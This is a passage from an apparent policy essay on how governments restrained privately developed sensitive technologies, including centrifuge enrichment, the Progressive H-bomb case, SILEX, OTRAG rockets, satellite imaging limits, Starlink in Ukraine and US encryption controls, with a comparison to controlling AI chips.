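The Atomic Energy Commission staff paper *Gas Centrifuge Method of Isotope Separation* (1960), which went to the commissioners in April, took these findings into account and supported classifying the technology. The staff first proposed giving domestic firms permits to see the government's centrifuge research if they shared all their own technical data and licensed their inventions to the government for a royalty.

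The staff saw that, under this plan, a firm that did not want the government's research could skip the permit and keep its results. In November they therefore proposed applying the terms to every permit for classified centrifuge information, even if the company had no use for the Commission's data. When the Commission published the draft rule in December, several companies questioned the need for classification and objected to giving up their data. In response, the Commission clarified that the terms applied "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired".

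According to the congressional report, the Atomic Energy Commission implied, but never openly announced, that a private engineer's own ideas about centrifuges were secret from birth. Firms could still do research if they shared the results with the government and followed its secrecy rules. According to Commission minutes from a later stage of the permit programme, a private enrichment business that used the Commission's technology would owe it three per cent of the revenue, while the government would owe a reasonable royalty if it used a company's inventions in its own plants.

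Few people worked under these rules. A Commission task force found that only 495 Americans held clearances for centrifuge information in late 1966, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and over 500,000 for nuclear weapons (cited in Burr 2015, *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*).

### Asking West Germany and the Netherlands for secrecy

The Commission could bind American firms, but it thought West Germany had the world's most advanced centrifuge programme. German and Dutch researchers wanted to make reactor fuel without depending on American supplies, and their work was unclassified. One Commission official warned that German publications could make any American secrecy pointless. He estimated that another 20 to 30 countries had the skills to develop the centrifuge.

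When Brazil tried to buy three low-capacity German centrifuges in 1954, the US State Department had the Allied occupation authorities in West Germany reject the sale. The occupation ended in 1955, so by 1960 the United States had to ask for West Germany's cooperation.

American officials held confidential talks in Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960. The Germans were willing but nervous, because secret nuclear research could look like a bomb programme and West Germany had promised not to build a bomb. They insisted on discretion and were furious when details appeared in an American trade publication. After more leaks in October, including a front-page story in *The New York Times*, the West German government announced that it would classify the work. The Dutch followed in early 1961. The four governments later called the arrangement a gentlemen's agreement.

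Nobody involved expected the secrecy to last forever. British experts pointed out that enough was already public for a country to build centrifuges that would be inefficient but still produce bomb material. John McCone, the Commission's chairman, said it might be almost impossible to control the secret but that "it is worth trying". Meanwhile, newspaper readers around the world learned how promising the centrifuge was from leaks about the secrecy talks.

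A second Union Carbide study in 1964 estimated that an industrial country would need eight years to build a plant on its own but only five with some knowledge of American progress. An intermediate country would need nine years without that knowledge and about seven with it. Secrecy might therefore delay each country by two or three years. The study's estimates of building time may have been too high, since a Union Carbide team of at most fifteen people had got a cascade running within about fifteen months. The team could draw on the work of Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had helped to develop a simpler centrifuge as a prisoner in the Soviet Union. The machine was not very hard to build with the right knowledge, so a single leak could undo much of the benefit of secrecy.

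In the mid-1970s, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs from the Dutch plant of URENCO, the enrichment consortium that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had formed. The designs were not enough to make a bomb, so Khan's network spent years buying parts and equipment abroad for a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta. He later passed the technology to Iran and North Korea. The agreement had kept the technology secret for about fifteen years before the theft, a respectable period given that three allied governments and their companies shared it.

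### *The Progressive* and the hydrogen bomb

The centrifuge companies had all been willing to deal with the government, but in 1979 The Progressive, a small Wisconsin magazine, was not. A judge had to decide whether the rules on Restricted Data bound a writer who had never held a security clearance or signed a secrecy agreement.

Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for *The Progressive*, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". He had worked out the hydrogen bomb's principle from published sources and conversations, and wanted to show that official secrecy was an illusion. On 27 February an editor sent the manuscript to the Department of Energy, which had inherited the Commission's secrecy powers, and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that parts of the manuscript were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them.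 The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) temporarily blocked publication of the article, then granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He acknowledged the heavy presumption against prior restraints and wrote that, to his knowledge, no American court had issued one like this before. The government wanted to block only certain technical passages. According to *The United States vs. The Progressive*, defence experts said the basic conceptual secret took up eleven lines of the manuscript, and they thought many competent scientists could work it out from public sources. But the physicist Hans Bethe swore that the design was not in the public literature.

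Warren agreed with Bethe that Morland had assembled something new, even if some of the pieces were public. He did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it might save a medium-sized country from pursuing approaches that would fail. He recalled that French physicists in the 1930s had overlooked a seemingly simple point about chain reactions, and that nobody had noticed for about a year. He doubted that the secret was as easy to work out as the defence claimed, because only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the first American test.

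The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers print a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren answered that those papers dealt with past events and that the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment. Most importantly, Congress had passed a statute on atomic data that authorised courts to enforce it by injunction. Under Justice Jackson's opinion on the steel seizure, the executive's power was therefore at its height.

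Warren saw a "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct.

The argument, though attractive, depends on how likely the second mistake is to cause the disaster, which Warren never estimated. He had found that the article would at most speed up the work of a country that already had scientists and industry. His reasoning would also let officials suppress almost any technical publication by describing a terrible enough outcome. Warren made a better, narrower argument that readers could debate government secrecy without the disputed passages, so the injunction harmed the public less than the magazine claimed.

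Warren had first offered to appoint five mediators, an idea he took from a brief by the Federation of American Scientists, but the parties did not agree. In June, after a closed hearing, Warren denied a motion to lift the injunction. By then the magazine's supporters had found weapons reports containing similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that described the design.

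The government then dropped the case, ending a restraint that had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* records that the magazine published the article that November. No appeals court ruled on the merits, so Warren's preliminary decision is still the main judicial authority for treating information that a private person works out independently as Restricted Data.

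### SILEX

In the next well-known case, the company had good reasons to cooperate. In 1992, Australian scientists developed SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. Its details are secret, but Laser Focus World's *Laser uranium enrichment returns from the dead* describes the likely principle, a laser tuned to excite gas molecules that contain uranium-235. Critics feared that SILEX would make enrichment plants easier to build and hide, as the centrifuge had done.

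The developer, Silex Systems, signed an agreement in 1996 with the United States Enrichment Corporation, which funded the work until 2002. American secrecy law did not by itself apply to a laboratory in Australia, and the two governments had to negotiate a new agreement to cover the deal. In June 2001, the US Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* formally classified parts of the technology as "privately generated Restricted Data". Laser Focus World's *Fuel-enrichment method garners GE contract* repeats a Greenpeace report that dates the classification to 1996, but the official notice is better evidence.

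Secrecy News (2001) reported that the owners did not contest the decision. They had little reason to, since they needed an American partner and secrecy kept the method from competitors. The department issued the notice under a 1998 rule, which it had adopted after public interest groups objected to making private information secret at all. The rule allowed only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy to classify such information, in writing and with public notice. This modest safeguard made a senior official answer for each decision.

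*A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* (Aftergood, 2007) explains that the case looked odd to specialists because the US government can normally classify only information that it owns or controls. SILEX was not unique. The Federation of American Scientists later published a correction in which one official recalled a similar decision about another laser enrichment method. A former official remembered that the government had also treated some laser fusion work by the private company KMS Fusion as secret in the early 1970s.

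Commercial development of SILEX continued despite the secrecy around it. General Electric took over the American project, and in 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, approved a laser enrichment plant at Wilmington, North Carolina. The Federation of American Scientists and other arms control groups argued against the technology because of the proliferation risk. The company never built the plant, so the licence provides little evidence about whether a private firm can run such a process without the technology spreading.

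### Uranium and AI chips

People who want governments to control advanced AI often compare it with nuclear weapons. The strength of the comparison depends on whether AI requires anything as scarce and controllable as fissile material. Morland could publish the principle of the hydrogen bomb, but his readers had no plutonium, so governments could still control the scarce material after the secrets leaked.

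To train a frontier model, a company needs algorithms, data, skilled staff, electricity and a very large number of specialised chips. An engineer can carry algorithms to a new employer in his head, as he could the contents of Morland's article, and most data is also easy to copy. Model weights, the numbers learned in training, are a bigger problem for governments because they are the finished product. After Khan left the Netherlands with designs, he needed years to build a plant, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough computing power to run it.

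Chips are the best candidate for the role in AI that uranium plays in nuclear technology. Those who make this comparison point out that chips are physical objects, which officials can count and nobody can send electronically. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, using lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. A data centre large enough to train a frontier model also uses as much electricity as a town, so it is hard to hide.

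In 1946 the US government already owned nearly all the fissile material in the country, and hardly anyone had a civilian use for it. AI chips, by contrast, are private property, and the same chip can train a model, recommend films or forecast the weather. A government that copied the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 by taking ownership of the chips would have to compensate some of the richest companies in the world. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given level of AI capability, whereas even the most economical bomb design needs some fissile material.

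Supporters of chip controls can fairly reply to the point about ownership that uranium has civilian uses too, and that nuclear controls survived the switch to private fuel in 1964 because they relied mainly on licences. The Act of 1946 also exempted unimportant quantities of ore and small research facilities, so a rule for chips could exempt ordinary computers and cover only the largest clusters. A control can also be useful without being permanent. If secrecy about centrifuges was worth trying for a delay of two or three years, a similar delay in AI might be worth a lot.

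The centrifuge cut the power needed for a small uranium enrichment plant to a few megawatts, which let a country hide the plant in an ordinary building. More efficient training could similarly weaken chip controls by reducing the number of chips needed to train a given AI model. For now, chip controls probably give a government substantial influence over who can train the next frontier model, but much less over who can match today's models in a few years, and hardly any over copies of model weights that are already outside the developer's control.

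## Private rockets and commercial satellites

Nuclear controls depended on a scarce material, but a space rocket needs no such material. In the 1970s a West German company tried to build one from steel tubes, ordinary industrial propellants and car parts. Several governments feared the rocket would become a missile and wanted the company stopped, although it was not clear that the company had broken any law.

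### OTRAG in Zaire

The engineer Lutz Kayser founded OTRAG (Orbital Transport- und Raketen-Aktiengesellschaft) in 1975. Most rockets consist of a few large, expensive stages. Kayser wanted instead to mass-produce one small unit, a tube 27 centimetres wide and 16 metres long with a simple engine at the bottom, and to bundle as many as a payload required. Compressed gas pushed the propellants into the engine, so it needed no pumps, and windscreen-wiper motors worked the valves. The company hoped to put satellites of one to ten tonnes or more into orbit at about a tenth of the usual cost. Private investors funded it, many of them attracted by tax write-offs.

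OTRAG also needed an empty place to launch from. In 1975 and 1976 it negotiated a lease with the government of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for roughly 100,000 square kilometres in the east of the country. The first test rocket flew on 18 May 1977. According to The Week (2020), another launch succeeded in May 1978, but in June a third rocket nosedived soon after take-off as Zaire's president, Mobutu Sese Seko, watched.

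By then the company had become a diplomatic problem. Zaire's neighbour Angola was a Soviet ally, and Soviet media described the range as a West German missile site. The American reporter Tad Szulc, quoted in Reason's *African Deception* (1978), similarly alleged that West Germany was using OTRAG as a front to test cruise missiles and intermediate-range ballistic missiles, with American approval and in breach of the 1954 treaty that limited its rearmament.

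The documents are hard to reconcile with the story that OTRAG was a front for a secret missile programme in Zaire. In late April 1978 the US secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, asked the CIA what the company was doing there. He would hardly have needed to ask if his government had approved such a programme. The agency's director replied on 2 May with an assessment and an alleged copy of the lease, which a Paris magazine had published the previous August (CIA cover note, *West German Rocket Firm OTRAG*, 1978). *Geopolitics and Technological Containment of Private Spaceflight* (2025) also lists West Germany itself among OTRAG's main opponents, along with the United States and the Soviet Union, which would be odd if the company were a front. All three worried that the technology would reach hostile states.

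When rebels invaded Shaba province in May 1978, a newspaper claimed that East Germany had been given the job of destabilising Mobutu for the Warsaw Pact, according to *Attack 'aims to end rocket tests'*, a wire report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. The report offered no evidence linking the invasion to the rockets. The same rebel movement had invaded in March 1977, two months before OTRAG's first launch, so it evidently had other reasons to fight Mobutu. Still, the claim shows how easily people could believe that a private rocket range had brought war to its host country.

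The House of Lords discussed the matter on 16 November 1978. One peer asked what OTRAG was, and another wanted an inquiry through the United Nations or the Western European Union, the defence organisation that monitored limits on West German weapons (Hansard, 1978).

The Week reports that after the failed launch, under American, Soviet and French pressure, Mobutu let the Germans stay but forbade further launches. He cancelled the lease the following spring. JPRS's *Translations on Sub-Saharan Africa* (1979), a US government collection of foreign press reports, lists an article of 25 April on the termination. Accounts sympathetic to the company also blame Chancellor Helmut Schmidt for pressing Mobutu to cancel. Kayser's supporters suspected that France wanted to protect Ariane, the French-led European launcher, from a cheap competitor. That motive is plausible but does not rule out a sincere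 fear of missiles.

### Gaps in West German export law

West Germany did have one legal power, export licensing, and extended it while the company was still launching. Its export rules had required a licence only for rockets suitable for military use, so a firm could argue that its satellite launcher was exempt. On 3 May 1978 the government published a decree that closed this gap. The Bundestag's *Aufhebbare Sechsunddreißigste Verordnung zur Änderung der Ausfuhrliste* (1978) reprints the decree and the reasons for it. From the next day, anyone exporting a rocket or a specially designed rocket part needed a licence, whatever its purpose. The rule also covered experimental models and exempted only very small items such as fireworks and toys.

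The decree did not mention OTRAG, but in the attached explanation the government noted that private companies were increasingly developing rockets. It warned that a firm could export one as a civilian product and seriously damage West Germany's foreign relations. The government did not have to prove that a rocket was a weapon, because the foreign trade act already allowed it to restrict exports to protect foreign relations or peace between nations. Issuing a decree was also faster than passing a statute, although parliament could revoke the decree.

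A year later, the new rule had not settled the matter politically. The index of the Bundestag's sitting on 16 May 1979 lists two questions from a Social Democratic member about OTRAG's exports of rockets and parts to Zaire (Bundestag, 1979). Zaire had already ended the lease by then.

OTRAG next moved to Libya, where it began launching from a desert site near Sabha in 1981. This move was much more alarming than its work in Zaire, because Muammar Gaddafi's government was openly seeking long-range weapons. The West German government could refuse to license exports of rocket parts, but it had no general power to stop German engineers from working on rockets abroad. Other rules covered the transfer of only some technical knowledge.

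The West German government closed this second gap only in 1990, with a decree set out in the Bundestag's *Aufhebbare Achte Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (1990). West German residents now needed a licence to help develop, make or test guided rockets abroad if the rockets could carry weapons. The rule also applied to Germans living abroad who held West German identity papers or would have needed them if they lived in West Germany. The decree exempted work in most allied countries and on European Space Agency projects. The government justified the decree by saying that German technicians' work on rocket projects in Egypt, Argentina and Iraq had seriously damaged the country's foreign relations. It did not mention Libya, although a similar rule a decade earlier would have covered OTRAG's staff there.

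Without such a law, the West German government relied on pressure. OTRAG left Libya and launched its last rocket from northern Sweden on 19 September 1983. It closed later that decade after 18 launches, none of which put a satellite in orbit. Its founder, Kayser, stayed on in Libya for some time, which suggests that the pressure worked better on the company than on him.

Restraint in this case came mostly from diplomacy. Mobutu had the legal right to close a range on his own territory, but he did so because foreign governments persuaded him. The 1978 decree was the main West German legal restraint, and it could not restrict what the engineers already knew. In 1987 seven Western governments agreed on the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of common export limits for missile technology. These limits also covered space launchers, since a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can usually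 carry a warhead.

### Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty

International law also gave governments a reason to care about private rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for states, while the United States wanted to leave room for private companies. Their compromise, Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, permits private activity but makes states bear "international responsibility" for their "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. It also requires the "appropriate" state to authorise private activities and supervise them continuously.

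Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty differs considerably from the ordinary rules on attribution and due diligence. A state complaining about a private satellite under the article would not have to show that the company's government knew of the breach, gave instructions or controlled the operation. Many lawyers read the article as making a company's breach of the treaty its state's own breach. Others think the state is responsible only for ensuring that companies comply. Even on this narrower reading, a government breaks the treaty if it lets a company operate in space without permission, or grants permission and then stops supervising the company.

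Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch must pay for damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was negligent. Several states can therefore be liable for one private rocket.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty does not define a national activity or identify the appropriate state to supervise it, so it did not settle which state was responsible for OTRAG, a West German company with a range in Zaire. The test rockets OTRAG flew there climbed only a few tens of kilometres, so they arguably never entered outer space. West Germany had joined the treaty in 1971 but had no general licensing law for space companies. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches, the Federal Communications Commission licenses radio frequencies and the Commerce Department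 licenses private satellites that photograph the Earth.

### Limits on satellite images

An American company needs a licence to operate an imaging satellite, and since the 1990s these licences have given the government a power that officials call shutter control. If the secretary of defense or the secretary of state requests it, the Commerce Department can order a firm to temporarily stop photographing an area or selling the pictures. Rules from 2020 exempt satellites whose images are no better than those foreign companies sell. Without this exemption, American firms under an order would lose customers while comparable images remained available elsewhere.

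Congress has imposed one permanent limit, a 1996 law that forbids the government to license American images of Israel more detailed than those commercially available from other sources. According to the website KeepTrack (2026), officials first set the limit at two metres of ground per pixel and later lowered it to 0.4 metres. The change came in 2020, after foreign companies had been selling sharper images for years. The law is unusual because it protects one foreign country in peacetime, but it could work only while American companies were ahead of foreign ones.

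Shutter control is awkward to use in a war, when journalists most want the pictures. News organisations have long argued that it amounts to a prior restraint, and no court has settled the question. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the US military's mapping agency avoided the issue by buying exclusive rights to images of the area from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite. The operator, Space Imaging, could not complain of censorship because it had agreed to the sale, which paid it about $1.9 million a month for roughly two months.

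By 2025 the US government was a large, regular buyer of satellite images and could use that position against an ally. In March of that year, while pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia, it suspended Ukrainian accounts on a portal through which it shared images from the company Maxar. It restored access within days, after talks in Saudi Arabia. The government did not need shutter control to do this because it ran the programme and decided who could use it.

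The most extensive restriction so far came during the war that began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. By 10 March, Planet Labs, a Californian company with a large fleet of imaging satellites, was delaying its Middle East images by two weeks. Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using them in attacks. Arana (2026), in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, reported that Vantor, formerly Maxar, was also delaying or blocking images.

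On 4 April Planet went further and announced that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely. It told customers in an email, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, that the US government had asked all providers to do this "voluntarily". Vantor said nobody had contacted it (Shakil, 2026), so it is unclear how widely officials made the request. Planet backdated the policy to 9 March and, according to Space War (2026), would release some images case by case, for instance for urgent needs.

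The trade publication SatNews (2026) reported that Planet had lifted the limits by early July. It attributed the limits to "administrative directives", but Planet's own email is better evidence that the government made a request. SatNews also reported that the satellites kept taking pictures throughout, while software hid the images from customers. When Planet reopened the archive, researchers who had lost access for months could use the preserved images to examine the damage at Isfahan and Bushehr.

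The delay still deprived news organisations of one of their few ways to verify strikes in places reporters could not safely reach, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026). The policy was also limited because a request to American companies does not affect Sentinel, a European public satellite programme that gives its images away. Sentinel's images are much coarser than Planet's best, but the article uses one to show a fire at a port on the Gulf of Oman.

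Planet had reasons to agree to the request, since it needs government licences and sells images to government agencies. Whatever the company's motives, the government limited what the public could see of a war it was fighting, without having to justify the decision to a court.

### Starlink and Crimea

In the Iran case the government wanted a company to withhold images, while in Ukraine the worry was that a company would withhold a service the army needed. SpaceX began supplying Starlink terminals shortly after the Russian invasion of February 2022. It donated part of the equipment and service, and foreign governments and other donors paid for much of the rest.

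In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The boats relied on Starlink and lost their connection. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, published a year later, reported that Musk had secretly ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Isaacson soon corrected this, saying that coverage had never been active there, that the Ukrainians had wrongly assumed it was, and that Musk had refused their urgent request to switch it on. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He also argued that US sanctions prevented the company from serving Crimea without government approval.

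The correction matters because refusing to extend a service is different from cutting it off during an attack. But Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered an actual shutdown in parts of southern Ukraine, including Kherson, that same month, during a Ukrainian offensive there. SpaceX disputed the report. In either case, a private individual made a decision that would normally belong to a government, and foreign states had to accept the result.

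A company's wartime service to a foreign army led Russia to threaten commercial satellites. In October 2022 a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that "quasi-civilian" satellites could be legitimate targets for retaliation. The White House replied that it would respond to any attack on American infrastructure.

SpaceX told the Pentagon that autumn that it could not keep paying for Starlink service in Ukraine indefinitely. On 1 June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying the service for Ukraine from the company, but it would not disclose the price or terms. According to Isaacson, Musk had agreed to give the US military control over some of the terminals so that he no longer had to decide where they would work.

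### Control by contract and control by licence

A licence lets a government restrain a company without buying anything from it. The government can write the conditions before a crisis begins, and they apply whoever the customer is. But a licence mainly gives the government power to stop a company from doing something. The Commerce Department could have ordered Planet to withhold its pictures, but no satellite licence gave officials an obvious way to make SpaceX extend its service to Crimea. They would have had to pay the company or use a law that can compel it to act, such as the Defense Production Act.

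A government can use a contract to secure a service and specify where it must work, but only if the company agrees. It can also use one to keep images from other buyers, as with the Ikonos pictures in 2001. Buying exclusive rights from one American firm made sense then because few others could offer pictures as sharp. Today a government would have to pay several firms, and foreign firms could still sell similar images.

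The two methods also have different implications for responsibility. Russia has better grounds for treating a Ukrainian drone's connection as an American act if the Pentagon decides where the drone can connect than if Musk decides alone. The contract reduces the risk that a company will make foreign policy by itself, but it involves the government more closely in the fighting. Article VI already requires the United States to supervise SpaceX's satellites, although lawyers can argue about whether that responsibility extends to what a customer does with the signal.

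The rules for satellite licences are public, but the terms of the Pentagon's Starlink contract are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether SpaceX kept a right to refuse particular military uses. The government also had little choice of supplier when it negotiated the contract, because no other company in 2023 had a comparable network to offer Ukraine.

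## Encryption software

Encryption software is much harder to control than SpaceX's satellite network. SpaceX owned the only network of its kind, so officials knew whom to negotiate with, but one programmer can write encryption software at home and anyone with a copy can make more for free. From the 1970s until 2000, the US government tried to restrain encryption through the patent system, through weapons export law and, for a few years, by promoting an encryption chip for which it held copies of the keys.

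Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments wanted to control it mainly because they read each other's messages. In the Second World War, Allied codebreakers read traffic that German forces had encrypted with the Enigma machine. The National Security Agency (NSA), founded in 1952, still intercepts foreign communications for the United States. *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit appeals court ruling on a mathematician's right to publish code, quotes a State Department official who said that if encryption products spread, foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could more easily hide information from the US government. American export law therefore listed encryption as a munition, along with tanks and missiles.

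This caused little trouble while the main users were armies and embassies. But in the 1970s banks and computer companies began to need encryption, and university researchers began to publish on it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key over an open line.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government suppress an invention when the inventor applies for a patent, even if the work received no public funding. Patent Office examiners check each application against defence agencies' lists of sensitive technology and show the agencies any matches. If the head of an agency thinks disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the commissioner of patents must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but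 the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who discloses the invention risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Federal Register (2025) describes much the same procedure.

*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. Inventors could claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders. The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". David Pelton Moore, who invented a rubber-based explosive, testified that a mining union had been interested in financing its production until a year-long order in the 1950s ended that interest.

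On 21 April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. It covered a cipher device he had developed with a public research grant. His department might already have sent his technical report to people who asked for it, and Davida worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked it.

In *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978), Bremer circulated a copy of an order that was almost certainly Davida's. It required the recipient to warn any American who already knew about the invention. If a foreigner had seen the invention, the recipient had to report the foreigner's name and address to the Patent Office and not tell the foreigner about the order.

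Newspapers picked up the story, and the Patent Office withdrew the order in June. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called it a bureaucratic error. A middle manager had asked for secrecy over material that was already in print.

The Patent Office issued another secrecy order at about the same time to Carl Nicolai and his partners, who had invented a cheap scrambler for telephone and radio calls. *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) quotes an internal history showing that the NSA was divided over the device. Two directorates opposed secrecy, and one official wrote that so many similar systems were public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The directorate responsible for interception disagreed. Inman approved the order because he thought doubtful cases should be decided in favour of national security. The Patent Office lifted the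 order in October, and the inventors got their patent in 1980. Inman complained that the affair had given the inventors free advertising.

The Act also had an obvious gap, because by Inman's account Davida would have faced no secrecy order if he had published in an academic journal instead of applying for a patent. Inman wanted broader authority, similar to the government's power over atomic energy information, but Congress did not grant it. The NSA also tried to use research funding as a means of control. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, that it would not fund parts of his proposal because the NSA wanted to fund them itself. Adleman said he would not take the agency's money because he feared it might classify his results and cut off his funding if he objected.

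The Invention Secrecy Act is still in use. Patent Office figures in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in fiscal 2020. The NSA sponsored only two of the 356, which suggests that encryption is now a small part of the system, although outsiders cannot check what the orders cover. A less official source, the video *Your patent sucks*, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025, with 18 new orders on private inventors. The Federation of American Scientists calls such orders a constitutionally suspect form of prior restraint.

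### PGP and the limits on key length

Export law also applied to people who never sought a patent. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt email securely enough to withstand any known attack. Someone posted it on Usenet, a network of internet discussion groups, in June 1991, and it soon spread abroad. As Arthur reported in *The Independent*, the United States classed PGP as a munition, and exporting it without a licence was punishable by up to 51 months in prison.

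Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann from 1993 until 11 January 1996, when the prosecutor, William Keane, dropped the case. According to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put the program on the internet himself. His lawyer, Dubois, published Keane's letter to him in *News Release* (1996). Prosecutors gave no reasons for their decision. They may have doubted that they could prove who had exported the program, or feared that a court would strike down the export rules. The investigation had made PGP famous and had not removed any copies from foreign computers.

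The export rules also treated printed code differently from code on disks. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the program's text as programmers write it, as a book. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, lists a court declaration on how the publisher produced the book and submitted it for export review. The 1996 export rules exempted printed code, although the government reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program, so nobody had to export any software.

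Export controls worked better on large companies, which needed licences and had a lot to lose. From 1992 the government quickly approved exports of mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all, and each extra bit doubles the number. Netscape, the leading web browser company, offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. From 1996 IBM used 64-bit keys in Lotus Notes abroad, but gave the NSA 24 bits of each key, which left it 40 to guess.

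Encryption keys within these limits soon gave users little protection. In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break one of Netscape's 40-bit keys in eight days. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to break, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

### The Clipper chip

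In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed to let Americans have strong encryption as long as the government could decrypt it. The NSA had designed the Clipper chip for telephones, with an 80-bit key and a secret algorithm called Skipjack. Each chip had its own permanent key, which the government split into two parts. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, the National Institute of Standards and Technology held one part and an office in the Treasury held the other, so neither could decrypt anything alone.

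When two Clipper phones connected, they agreed on a temporary key for the call. Each chip then sent a 128-bit block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the encrypted temporary key, the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could read the serial number, ask the two agencies for their halves of that chip's permanent key, and combine them to recover the temporary key and listen to the call. The receiving chip would not decrypt a call unless the checksum was valid, which should have stopped people from leaving the block out.

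In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the checksum was too short. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed. On the card that Blaze tested, this took about forty minutes on average. The other chip would accept the fake block, but the police would find nothing useful in it. The NSA replied that few callers would wait that long to make a call. This was reasonable for telephones but less so for email or stored files, where a delay matters little. The government planned to use the same escrow system for those too.

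The flaw embarrassed the government, but buyers already had little interest in Clipper. The algorithm was secret, so outside experts could not freely examine it. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone whose keys the US government held, and American companies wanted to sell to foreign customers. Because the scheme was voluntary, criminals could use something else. AT&T had planned to sell a secure phone with ordinary encryption before officials persuaded it to switch to Clipper, and the government became the main customer. It tried to use its purchasing power to create a standard, but private buyers did not adopt it.

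### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. He had noticed that export law controlled encryption but not hash functions, which reduce any piece of data to a short fingerprint. Snuffle turned a hash function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction was absurd. The State Department told Bernstein he needed a licence to export both the code and his academic paper about it. It withdrew the claim about the paper only after he sued in 1995.

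The Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein in May 1999. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. The majority answered that programmers write source code for people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, as economists use graphs. A computer cannot run source code until another program translates it. In the majority's view, protected speech remains protected even when it is also useful.

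The licensing rules were therefore a prior restraint, and they lacked the safeguards that the Supreme Court requires: a short, fixed deadline for decisions, prompt judicial review, and a duty on the censor to go to court and justify the restraint. Officials had ninety days to decide on an encryption licence, but no deadline applied once they referred the case to the president, and the rules barred judicial review. The majority also cited a 1996 report by the National Research Council in which software companies said they had reason not to voice their complaints about the system.

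The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought encryption code was closer to a machine than to an essay, because most people who download it want to hide their messages and have no interest in reading it. This is a fair description of most users, but it does little for the researcher who needs permission to publish. Nelson would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but not that they were invalid for everyone.

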